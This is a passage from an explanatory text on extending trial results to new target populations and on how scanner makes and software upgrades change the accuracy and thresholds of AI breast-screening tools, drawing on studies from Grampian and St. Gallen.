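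In general, let $x$ be a group of patients, $\tau(x)$ the effect in that group in the trial, and $p^*(x)$ the group's share of the target's patients. The star marks the target setting. The predicted effect is

$$\tau^*=\sum_x \tau(x)\,p^*(x).$$

An analyst can get the same answer by weighting individual women. Each first-screen woman in the trial then counts as 0.6/0.2 = 3 women, and each of the others as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With many characteristics, the groups become too small for this. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates each person's probability $p$ of being in the trial and weights them by $(1-p)/p$. Both methods give the same weights in the simple example. If the analyst pools the trial with an equally large sample from the new programme, a quarter of the first-screen women in the pool come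 from the trial, so $p$ = 0.25 and their weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

Weighting reduces precision, because some people count more than others. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is half the real sample, so a trial of 100,000 women would give roughly the precision of 50,000. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, use extreme weights and the effective sample size to check whether a trial and a target population overlap too little.

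Dahabreh and colleagues tried the method on an American trial of heart surgery from the 1970s. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to be randomized and 1,319 declined. In the trial, the ten-year risk of death was 17.4% with surgery and 20.4% without it, a reduction of 3.0 percentage points. Estimates of the reduction for the patients who had declined ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points. All the confidence intervals included zero, and the patients who declined were so similar to those who agreed that the adjustment could not have changed much.

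### Exchangeability and positivity

Dahabreh and colleagues list five conditions for such a prediction. Three concern the trial itself, and a well-run randomized trial normally meets them. The other two connect the trial to the target:

- Exchangeability: patients who match on the measured characteristics would, on average, have the same outcomes in both settings if they got the same care.
- Positivity: every kind of patient in the target had some chance of being in the trial, as far as the characteristics that matter for exchangeability are concerned.

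A hospital that only wants to know how many *extra* cancers it will find needs only a weaker form of exchangeability, in which the effects match but the outcomes may differ. Even this weaker condition fails if an unmeasured effect modifier is more common in one setting than in the other. Suppose that the gain of 3 per 1,000 at first screens was an average of 6 among women with dense breasts and 0 among the rest, and that half of the trial's first-screen women had dense breasts. If only a quarter do in the new programme, the gain at first screens will be 1.5 per 1,000, and the overall gain will be 1.3 rather than the 2.2 predicted by reweighting for screening history.

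Data from the target population can occasionally reveal that exchangeability has failed, although Dahabreh and colleagues call it "a strong and untestable assumption". Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, had such data for a lung cancer screening trial. The trial had compared CT scans with chest X-rays in smokers and former smokers, and they used the 51,274 participants with complete data. The target population was the American public, represented by 951 people from a national health survey who met most of the trial's entry criteria. CT screening was not yet readily available, so the survey showed how eligible people fared without it.

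Within six years, 153 of the 951 (16%) had died, compared with 3,265 of the 51,274 trial participants (6%). Adjusting for thirteen characteristics, including age, smoking history and heart disease, closed only part of the gap. The predicted risk without CT was still too low by about 7% (evidently percentage points). Presumably the trial's volunteers were healthier in ways that these characteristics did not capture.

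Robertson and colleagues then carried over only the relative risk and took the baseline risk from the survey, which gave a 1.23 percentage point reduction in deaths. They regard this as the more plausible analysis because it agrees with the observed baseline. But they had taken that baseline from the survey, so the agreement was guaranteed and is no evidence that the relative risk carries over.

Where no such check exists, an analyst can estimate how much an error would change the prediction. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) does this with bias functions, which are assumed differences between matched patients in the two settings. ("Sensitivity" here means how much the result depends on the assumptions, not how well a test detects disease.) For example, if the gain in every group were 1 per 1,000 smaller in the new programme than in the trial,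 the prediction would fall from 2.2 to 1.2 per 1,000.

### A scanner that the trial never used

Positivity fails completely when the target uses a make of scanner that was absent from the trial. The weight for a group is its share in the target divided by its share in the trial, and the new scanner's share in the trial is zero. An analyst cannot weight any trial patient to represent the women imaged on that scanner, and recruiting more women at the same sites would not change this. The gap exists even if nobody recorded which scanner took each image. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) explains that the population to which a trial's results can apply does not depend on which characteristics the researchers measured.

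Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, created the same problem on purpose. They took a trial of text messages that offered people either a home kit or a clinic visit to test for sexually transmitted infections, and removed all the women. Then they tried to predict the effect in a simulated clinic where 57% of the patients were women. They compared three responses, each of which has a counterpart for scanners:

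- Narrow the target. The clinic gets a prediction for men only, and a hospital gets one only for women whose images come from the trial's make of machine.
- Leave the characteristic out. This assumes that men can stand in for women, or that the make of scanner does not change the effect.
- Bring in outside knowledge about the missing group, with a range that reflects how uncertain it is.

After narrowing the target, the clinic must still decide what to offer women. Zivich and colleagues argue that both restrictions are a special case of the third approach, in which the outside knowledge about women is that they need no adjustment. In their example, only the third approach, given good outside knowledge, answered the original question accurately.

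A rough range may be enough for a decision. Suppose that 70% of the women in a programme are imaged on the make of machine used in the trial, where the tool finds 2 extra cancers per 1,000 women, and that the gain on the other, untried machines is an unknown $g$ per 1,000. The overall gain per 1,000 is then 1.4 + 0.3$g$, so the programme as a whole will find more cancers unless $g$ is below about −4.7. If $g$ is negative but above that threshold, the programme will find more cancers overall but fewer among women imaged on the untried machines.

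Dahabreh and colleagues point out that a trial need not include every hospital's location if location makes no difference after accounting for other variables. A scanner's make affects patients mainly by changing their images, which in turn changes the model's scores. If a hospital could measure that change, it might not need trial patients imaged on its own scanner.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a method for tracing an effect through its steps. They start with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. They then make it a selection diagram by adding a square for each way the two settings may differ, with an arrow to the variable it affects. If no square points to a variable, the process behind that variable is assumed to be the same in both settings, and the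 argument for transporting the effect depends on these assumptions.

Their examples show why an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which formula to use. A trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment, and the analyst wants to predict it for New York, where people score differently on a language test. The score has no influence on the treatment's effect, but age does, and older people have better language skills. The effect will differ in New York if people there are older, but not if they are the same age and learn languages earlier. In the second case, reweighting by language score would introduce an error. When nobody has recorded age, the two possibilities can produce identical data.

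Breast density could cause the same confusion. A hospital's software may rate more women as having dense breasts because more of them do, or because it measures density differently. Reweighting by the ratings is right only if the women's breast density really differs.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, drew such diagrams for medical images. To decide which way an arrow points, they ask whether the diagnosis would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A laboratory's biopsy result would not, so disease is a cause of the image. A tumour outline that a radiologist draws on the image would, so there the image is the cause. In their diagrams, acquisition shift and a change in prevalence enter at different points. For an AI tool in screening, the main chain is

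$$\text{disease}\to\text{image}\to\text{flag}\to\text{decision}\to\text{outcome}.$$

Disease also affects the outcome directly, and the image also affects the decision directly, because the radiologist looks at it too. A square with an arrow pointing to the image represents a new scanner, and a square with an arrow pointing to disease represents a different prevalence.

### The flag as an intermediate step

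One of Pearl and Bareinboim's formulas is for settings that differ only in how an intermediate step responds to the treatment. They use it for a biological marker, such as cholesterol, that lies between a drug and a disease. Applied to an AI tool, the intermediate step is the flag. Let $a$ be care with the tool, $z$ the flag (1 if the model flags the case and 0 if not), and $y$ the outcome. The notation $do(a)$ means that someone sets the care to $a$, as a trial does, and $P^*$ marks probabilities in the target. Then

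$$P^*(y\mid do(a))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(a),z)\,P^*(z\mid do(a)).$$

The calculation takes the probability of the outcome for flagged and unflagged cases from the trial, and the share of flagged cases from the target hospital. If this calculation were right, a hospital could predict the tool's results by running it on last year's images and counting the flags, without knowing which patients had been ill.

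The formula depends on a flag meaning the same thing in both settings. Suppose 8 in every 1,000 women have cancer, and in the trial the model flagged 100 women per 1,000 with a sensitivity of 90%. For simplicity, suppose also that the clinic finds every cancer the model flags and misses the rest.

| Per 1,000 women in the trial | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
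| Without cancer | 92.8 | 899.2 | 992 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In the trial, therefore, 7.2% of flags led to a detected cancer. Suppose that on another scanner the model's sensitivity falls to 66%, while image noise causes enough extra false alarms to keep the total at 100 flags. The formula still predicts 7.2 detected cancers, because the number of flags has not changed. The true figure is 8 × 0.66 = 5.3. If the noise doubled the number of flags to 200, the formula would predict 14.4 detected cancers in a group with only 8 cancers.

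The error arises because either a tumour or noise can cause a flag. If the scanner is known to be noisy, any given flag is less likely to come from a tumour. The scanner and the disease are therefore statistically linked among flagged women, even if they are unconnected among women in general. Pearl and Bareinboim's rules for reading diagrams cover this pattern, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. The formula works in their drug example because the marker and the outcome have no common cause in that diagram, whereas with an AI tool, disease causes both the flag and the outcome.

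### Adding true disease status

The repair is to separate the women who have the disease from those who do not. Let $d$ be true disease status at the time of the image. The ordinary rules of probability give

$$P^*(y\mid do(a))=\sum_{d}\sum_{z}P^*(y\mid do(a),z,d)\,P^*(z\mid do(a),d)\,P^*(d\mid do(a)).$$

Two substitutions make this usable. The tool cannot change whether a woman already had cancer when she came for her image, so $P^*(d\mid do(a))$ is simply $P^*(d)$. And if the scanner affects outcomes only by changing the flag, then two women with the same disease status and the same flag have the same prospects in both settings, so the trial's figures can replace the target's in the first term. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables that allows this replacement *S-admissible*. The flag alone is not S-admissible here, but the flag and disease status together are, on that assumption.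 The result is

$$P^*(y\mid do(a))=\sum_{d}\sum_{z}P(y\mid do(a),z,d)\,P^*(z\mid do(a),d)\,P^*(d).$$

The middle term is the model's sensitivity in the target for women with cancer, and 1 minus its specificity there for women without cancer. In the simple example, the formula gives 8 × 0.90 = 7.2 detected cancers per 1,000 on the old scanner and 8 × 0.66 = 5.3 on the new one. Prevalence is a separate term, so a hospital with more cancer than the trial sites can enter its own figure.

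Radiologists also find some cancers without help and overlook some that the model flags. Suppose that in the trial they detected 95% of the flagged cancers and 50% of the others. Detections per 1,000 women are then

$$8\,(0.90\times 0.95+0.10\times 0.50)=7.2$$

on the old scanner and

$$8\,(0.66\times 0.95+0.34\times 0.50)=6.4$$

on the new one. The loss is now about 0.9 rather than 1.9, because the radiologists make up for some of what the model misses. The benefit of the tool is the difference between this figure and the number of cancers that the hospital finds without it, which it can take from its own records.

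Disease status may still be too coarse. Any other patient characteristic that affects both the image and the outcome, such as tumour size, creates the same problem. Suppose that half of the cancers are obvious, and radiologists find them with or without a flag, while the other half are subtle, and radiologists find them only with a flag. On the new scanner, the model flags 1.9 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. The hospital loses no detections if these are all obvious cancers, but loses 1.9 per 1,000 women if they are all subtle. The formula therefore needs the model's error profile, meaning its sensitivity and specificity for each relevant kind of patient on each scanner.

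*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) illustrates this with a simulation in which alerts help some patients much more than others. The patients most likely to fall ill gain little because their doctors are already watching them. Calculating from the simulation's numbers gives 48% survival with a model that is 62.5% accurate, and 71% with one that is 47.5% accurate. The less accurate model does better because it raises alerts for the patients who benefit.

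### Which evidence supplies which term

| Term | What it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $P(y\mid do(a),z,d)$: outcomes, given flag and disease status | Recorded flags, and follow-up to establish who had the disease, including among women without a flag | The trial |
| $P^*(z\mid do(a),d)$: the model's sensitivity and specificity in the target | The same software and threshold, and stored images from the target with known diagnoses | A local test |
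| $P^*(d)$: prevalence in the target | Records that include cancers found after screening | The hospital or a cancer registry |
| The claim that the first term is the same in the target | Knowledge of the readers, the care and what else the scanner changes | Neither the trial nor a local test |

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a general test for such formulas. An effect is transportable exactly when it can be rewritten so that every term specific to the target can be estimated by observation, without an experiment there. The middle term passes this test even though it contains $do(a)$, because the flag depends only on the image and the software. Running the model on a stored image therefore gives the same flag as using it in live care. By contrast, a hospital would have to give patients a new drug to learn how their cholesterol responds.

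This also partly avoids the extrapolator's circle. Steel recommended comparing the late stages of a mechanism, but a hospital that has not yet installed an AI tool can observe only the early stages, so the trial still adds information.

The trial's estimates may be imprecise where the new hospital most needs them. In the example, the model missed 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the trial, or about 40 cancers if 50,000 women were screened with the tool. The estimate that radiologists find half of the cancers the model misses is based on those 40 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%. On the new scanner, the model misses 2.7 cancers per 1,000, so the prediction depends on this estimate more than three times as heavily. Across that interval, the predicted 6.4 detections per 1,000 could range from about 6.0 to 6.8.

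Disease status is also hard to establish. If doctors investigate only recalled women, they count a missed cancer as a healthy case until it causes symptoms. An AI tool that leads to more biopsies can change the recorded diagnoses without changing who has a tumour, because the extra biopsies find tumours that would otherwise never have been discovered.

The hospital's own radiologists may also respond to the flags differently from those in the trial. Chen and Oberst point out that users trust a model less when it raises many false alarms, so a correct flag may do less good when it comes from a less reliable model. If a new scanner lowers specificity, it changes the middle term of the formula, and if radiologists then start to ignore the flags, the first term changes too. If a hospital lowers the threshold to recover lost sensitivity, the model will flag women whose scores were too low to be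 flagged in the trial, and nobody knows how radiologists treat such flags.

Researchers can sometimes replace an exact prediction with upper and lower limits. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a completed trial to bound the effect of a model the trial did not include. Like the repaired formula, the method separates cases by their true status. It assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, and that greater trust makes correct predictions more helpful and wrong ones more harmful.

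Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated judges who receive alerts about defendants, using data from a real experiment on bail decisions. They used a simulated trial of a model that raised alerts for 28% of defendants to predict the average outcome under a model that raised them for 80%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method put that average between 0.43 and 0.76, and the true value was 0.73. Chen and Oberst's earlier method, which does not use true status, gave a range 0.70 wide. The new range is still too wide for many decisions, and a hospital with a new scanner faces another obstacle. Researchers can run the new model on the trial's own cases, but nobody can obtain images of those patients from a scanner that was never used on them.

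### Rival diagrams that fit the same data

These formulas all derive predictions from assumptions, but none shows that the assumptions hold. Pearl and Bareinboim accept this, and their method requires the analyst to know beforehand, at least qualitatively, where the two settings may differ. Zhang and colleagues propose checks that can refute their assumptions, such as looking for worse outcomes after correct predictions than after wrong ones, but they stress that passing these checks does not confirm the assumptions.

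The new scanner shows how much can depend on a single arrow. In one diagram the scanner affects patients only through the model's flags, and the prediction is 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000. In another, radiologists also find the noisier images harder to read, so that they detect 85% of the flagged cancers instead of 95%, and 25% of the others instead of 50%. The prediction is then

$$8\,(0.66\times 0.85+0.34\times 0.25)=5.2.$$

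Both diagrams are fully consistent with the trial, which never used the scanner, and with the local test, which involves no radiologists. Testing the model on another 10,000 stored images would measure its sensitivity more precisely but would not show which diagram is right. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the general point that when two accounts agree on everything observable and differ only on the question at issue, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. The hospital might be able to decide between the diagrams by asking its radiologists to read a set of its own images with the model's flags and counting how many of the known cancers they find.

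## How scanners and image-processing software change a model's results

Two machines can produce different images of the same breast. Castro and colleagues build their definition of acquisition shift on this fact. Let $Z$ be the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and $X$ the image. Acquisition shift is a difference between settings in

$$P(X\mid Z),$$

the range of images that a given anatomy produces. The patients themselves may be exactly the same. If the disease takes a different physical form in the new population, the anatomy has changed instead, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift.

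Several shifts can occur together. In one example, developers train a model on high-quality research scans of mostly older patients with brain tumours, and a hospital then uses it on scans from weaker MRI machines. The images, the patients' ages and the mix of tumours all differ from the training data, so if accuracy fell, the hospital could not tell from that alone which change caused it. Acquisition shift can occur even when the scanner stays the same, for example if developers discard noisy images before training and the hospital keeps them.

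Acquisition shift, a difference in scanners or image-processing software, changes the model's sensitivity and specificity in the target setting. These make up one term in the formula that combines a trial with a local test.

### From X-rays to pixel values

Mammography machines differ in their detectors. Hologic and Siemens detectors use amorphous selenium and have pixels 70 micrometres wide, while GE detectors use a caesium iodide phosphor and have pixels 100 micrometres wide, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025). A calcium speck 0.3 mm across therefore spans about four pixels on a Hologic or Siemens machine and three on a GE machine.

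Software then changes the image twice, as *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* explains. The first step corrects for faulty detector elements and uneven response. The corrected image has far more brightness levels than the eye can distinguish, so a second step compresses the range, adjusts the contrast, and may sharpen edges or reduce noise. Each manufacturer has proprietary software for this second step, with several versions in use and many settings. Some suppliers adjust the settings to suit local radiologists' preferences.

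AI companies mostly design their products for these processed images, because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* points out that processing is meant to help a human viewer and probably removes some information. Images can also differ between machines of the same model. In *Automated quality control analysis for American College of Radiology (ACR) digital mammography*, two Fujifilm machines of the same model ran different software versions, and their images of a standard test object had significantly different pixel values.

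Image processing that a radiologist hardly notices may change a network's score. Suppose four neighbouring pixels at the edge of a lesion have the values 100, 100, 110 and 110. A simple sharpening filter doubles each pixel's value and subtracts half of each neighbour's, which changes the middle two to 95 and 115. The edge looks slightly crisper to a radiologist. But a network starts by computing weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, and a sum that measures the step at this edge is now 20 instead of 10. The filter also amplifies random noise. Because the network's weights are fixed after training, these differences can change its score unless it learned to ignore them during training.

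The X-ray dose also matters, because a lower dose makes a noisier image. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* reports an AI system's scores for repeated images of the same lesion in an artificial breast. At typical clinical settings, the scores ranged from 33 to 56, with a mean of 42. At about half the exposure, they ranged from 36 to 63, with a mean of 51. In most conditions, though, scores tended to rise with exposure, and they levelled off at high doses. The researchers had not expected so much variation between images taken at the same settings, and they did not establish its cause.

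Neural networks can detect which scanner an image came from. In *Name that manufacturer* (2020), a small network learned to identify which of two manufacturers' scanners produced a head CT scan, apparently from subtle patterns in the noise. In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (2019), Glocker, Robinson and colleagues matched 592 people from two brain MRI studies by age and sex. Even after careful processing to remove differences between the scans, a classifier could easily identify which study each scan came from.

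Such results sometimes reflect more than the scanner's influence. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) reports that classifiers could identify the site of a brain scan from the outline of the head, with an average accuracy per site of 73% to 86%. Part of the apparent scanner signature therefore came from head shape. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset* (2025) avoids this problem by using scans of the same artificial body from many CT machines. Image features still clustered by manufacturer, and scans from a single machine clustered by the software used to reconstruct them.

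A network that can identify which scanner produced an image does not necessarily use that information to detect disease. Finding out whether a particular model's results change requires testing it on images from the new equipment.

### A software upgrade in Grampian

In a study published in 2023, researchers in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, ran Mia 2.0.1, a commercial program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. The images came from five Hologic machines of the same model. Mia's developers had used images from four manufacturers' machines, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated the program on the model used in Grampian.

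Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and its preset threshold was 0.1117. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* explains that Kheiron set Mia 2.0's thresholds using data from other patients to balance sensitivity and specificity.

In Grampian the AUC was 0.95, so Mia ranked cancers above healthy cases very well. With the preset threshold, however, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the radiologists had recalled 5.0%. Its sensitivity was 97.3% and its specificity only 52.7%. (These sensitivities count only cancers that routine screening had found, so they overstate the share of all cancers that Mia would catch.)

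The researchers gave Kheiron a set of local examinations with known outcomes, including 200 confirmed cancers, and the company proposed a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers applied it month by month, the recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, at a different time on each. They checked the image headers, which hold technical information about each image, and found that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, still ran the old version, and Mia itself had not changed.

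Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% with the machines' old software and 23.8% to 38.6% with the new. The monthly recall rate for the first radiologist to read each examination was 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrades and 2.5% to 7.9% after them. The machines were upgraded on different dates, which is convincing evidence that the software caused the rise in Mia's recall rate, because a change in the women coming for screening would be unlikely to coincide with each machine's upgrade.

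The first readers' sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrades and 87.9% after them, and their specificity rose from 95.1% to 95.6%. For these upgrades, the evidence favours a diagram in which the machine affects patients only through the model's flags and does not make the images harder for radiologists to read. That evidence is not conclusive, because only 66 of the cancers came after the upgrades and the 95% confidence interval for the later sensitivity runs from roughly 78% to 94%. Hickman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which image processing changed how well radiologists detected tiny calcium deposits.

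Kheiron finally set two thresholds, 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The preset value had therefore been too low for these machines even before the upgrade. On 45,444 examinations that had played no part in setting the thresholds, the results were as follows:

| | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
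| First reader | 5.4% | 86.1% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 16,033 fewer women and missed 21 more of the 303 cancers. It would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader. Its makers recommend using it alongside human readers. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers.

### GEMINI and machines that stayed the same

In 2023, many of the same researchers put a later version, Mia 3, into live use in the Grampian service. They published the results in GEMINI's main report, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). Kheiron advised them to set new thresholds before starting, but they had neither the time nor the approvals, so they used thresholds based on the images from the earlier study.

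At the main threshold, Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the difference came from ordinary variation or from another software change before the study began. By then the machines were running version 1.10. The old thresholds had carried over fairly well, but the hospital paused all changes to its mammography machines during the study because of what had happened before. GEMINI's gain in cancer detection is therefore evidence of how a model performs on stable equipment with locally chosen thresholds.

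An upgrade during the study might have added a lot of work for the senior readers. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the radiologists had not recalled, and senior readers reviewed each case again. They recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Many of the other cases were easy to dismiss because in over half of them the earlier mammograms, which Mia does not use, showed no notable change. If an upgrade had tripled the flags, as one did in the earlier study, the readers would have had roughly 4,000 cases to review, and much of the expected saving in work would have been lost.

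As happened in Grampian, Google's AI needed a new threshold when it went into live use, Kelly, Wilson and Warren report. A Swedish study, VAI.B, has simulated choosing thresholds on one population and applying them to another.

### Three machines in one Swiss programme

Unlike Grampian, where one type of machine changed over time, the screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen used three types at once. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI 3.1, which scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from six sites. An iCAD executive told them that the program's training images had come mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no details. It had still licensed the program for all three machines in the study, including one from Philips.

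Blum and colleagues counted the cancers found at screening or within the following year. They chose thresholds using Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and calculated what would have happened if recall had depended on the AI alone.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
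| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Sensitivity, common threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity, common threshold of 23 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Threshold chosen for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity, machine's own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity, machine's own threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

Differences between the women do not seem to explain the low scores on Philips machines. After adjusting for age, breast density, family history, previous breast surgery and whether it was the woman's first screen, Blum and colleagues still found a mean score about 10 points lower on Philips than on the other two.

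Much of the problem would not have been visible in the programme's overall figures. With the common threshold, the AI would have detected 4.81 cancers per 1,000 women, not significantly fewer than the 5.07 radiologists had found. But 12 of the 16 screen-detected cancers it missed were on Philips images, which made up only a quarter of the total. The scores themselves could also put those women at risk, because a radiologist used to cancers scoring around 75 may be reassured by a score of 28.

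Separate thresholds reduced the share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7% across the programme. On Philips machines, they raised the number of detected cancers from 23 to 27 out of 35, a sensitivity of 77.1%. With only 35 cancers, each one accounts for almost 3 percentage points of sensitivity, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. There were also too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one part of the data and test them on another, so the results with separate thresholds are probably somewhat too good.

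### Shifted scores and lost discrimination

A new scanner can harm a model's results in two ways that call for different remedies. It may shift the scores without changing their order. If $s$ is the score that a case would get on the old scanner, its score on the new one is then $g(s)$, where $g$ is some increasing function. A threshold of $g(t)$ on the new scanner flags exactly the cases that a threshold of $t$ flagged on the old one, because

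$$g(s)\ge g(t)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad s\ge t.$$

Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC are unchanged. But if the new scanner lowers the scores of cancers relative to those of healthy cases, the ranking of cases changes and the model discriminates less well between the two groups. The hospital can then move the threshold to choose any point on the new ROC curve, but this cannot restore the old curve.

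As an invented example, suppose that healthy women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of women with cancer follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation but a mean of 2.5.

| | AUC | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 0.96 | 1.28 | 89% | 90% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 99% | 61% |
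| All scores rise by 1, new threshold | 0.96 | 2.28 | 89% | 90% |
| Only cancers' scores fall by 1 | 0.86 | 1.28 | 59% | 90% |
| Only cancers' scores fall by 1, new threshold | 0.86 | 0.28 | 89% | 61% |

A new threshold can restore both sensitivity and the false-positive rate if all scores have risen. But if only the scores for cancers have fallen, restoring sensitivity this way means flagging 39% of healthy women instead of 10%.

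A hospital can also notice a rise in all scores more easily than a fall in only the cancers' scores. When all scores rise by 1, the number of flags almost quadruples, and a hospital that counts them will see the change within weeks. The fall hardly changes the number of flags, because cancers are rare in screening. The hospital finds out only by checking which cancers the model missed, and interval cancers can take years to appear.

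Mia's scores appear to have shifted at Grampian, since the AUC was high even though the preset threshold performed badly, and two new thresholds prevented most of the false alarms. The reported AUC of 0.95 covers both software versions, so it does not prove that discrimination was equally good after the upgrade. But combining images scored on different scales usually lowers the AUC, because a healthy case on the new scale can outrank a cancer on the old one. Mia therefore probably ranked cases within each version at least as well as 0.95 suggests.

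The Swiss results are harder to classify. The low scores on Philips machines are clearly a shift, and the separate threshold recovered four cancers. Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on Philips remained poor and that a programme may have to stop using the AI on such a machine. This would follow if discrimination had been lost, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for a shift. Specificity was 92.0% on Philips, higher than on the other two machines, so an even lower threshold might have found more cancers while keeping specificity acceptable. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips, 86.8% on GE and 87.7% on Siemens, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size with 35 cancers.

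One reason to still suspect the model is that radiologists found 33 of the 35 cancers on Philips images without AI, so the images evidently contained enough information for a skilled reader. Until someone has tested the model on many more cancers imaged on Philips machines, a programme that uses these machines would be wise to keep two human readers for their images.

### Models that lost discrimination and models that kept it

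Hickman and colleagues provide a much clearer example of lost discrimination. They trained networks to recognize the quarter of women with the densest breasts, as measured by a commercial program. A network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. An AUC of 0.56 is close to chance, so no threshold could have made the network useful on GE machines. When they trained five more networks on separate sets of Hologic images, the AUCs on Hologic images all lay between 0.974 and 0.982, so random variation between training samples does not explain the drop.

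The researchers could not tell whether the detectors, the pixel sizes or the processing software caused the difference. Their networks were research models that measured density, not cancer, and each was trained on images from only about 2,200 women. A network trained on an equal mixture of images from the three makes did best overall, which supports the idea that varied training images help. It still did worse on GE images than on Siemens images.

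Commercial and better-developed models can tolerate much more variation between scanners. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that estimate a woman's risk of developing cancer after a normal-looking mammogram. It used 112,621 such mammograms from two English screening sites, one with Philips machines and one with GE. Within about five years, 1,225 of the women were diagnosed with cancer.

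| Model | AUC on Philips | AUC on GE |
|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DL-2 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| DL-3 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| DL-4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Of the four models, only DL-3 performed significantly worse at the site with Philips machines than at the other site. Each site used only one make of machine, so the patients differed along with the equipment. But if cancers had been harder to predict among the women at the Philips site, the other three models should have done noticeably worse there too. It is more likely that something about the Philips images reduced DL-3's performance. Hospitals cannot use this finding to choose a product, because agreements with the companies prevented the researchers from revealing which model was which.

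Rothwell and colleagues also did not test whether a preset threshold would have worked at both sites. They compared the models using the women whose scores were in each model's top 4% or 14%. With a preset threshold, a model could keep its AUC on both makes of machine and still flag far too many women on one of them.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found this pattern in mammograms and pathology slides. They trained a cancer-detection network, chose a threshold on Hologic images, and then tested it on images from three other makes. The AUC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed on all three. On IMS Giotto images, Youden's index was only 0.30. Sharpening the Hologic images to imitate a software update also changed this balance.

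For the pathology slides, they trained a network on tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from two others, which stained their tissue differently. The network's AUC held up there too. Even with the old threshold, Youden's index was 0.87 at one new hospital and 0.86 at the other, so the staining differences did little to reduce its overall accuracy.

Their remedy adjusts the scores and leaves the threshold alone. It works in three steps:

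1. Collect scores from the new scanner and from a reference set, without any diagnoses.
2. Find each new score's rank among the scores from the new scanner.
3. Replace it with the score that has the same rank in the reference set.

On the IMS Giotto images, this adjustment raised Youden's index from 0.30 to 0.65, and 250 examinations were enough to make it. It also restored much of the scores' meaning, which a new threshold alone would not do. That would help a radiologist who sees the scores and reads images from several machines. But because the method keeps the cases in the same order, it leaves the AUC unchanged and cannot recover lost discrimination.

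The method also assumes that the disease is about as common at the new clinic as in the reference set. After the adjustment, the model flags roughly the same share of patients on the new scanner as in the reference set. In a clinic with many more cancers, the method would therefore treat some high scores as an effect of the scanner and lower them. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend matching the reference set to the new clinic's prevalence where this is known, and advise against automatic correction when nobody knows why the scores have changed.

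## How patient mix and disease prevalence change a model's results

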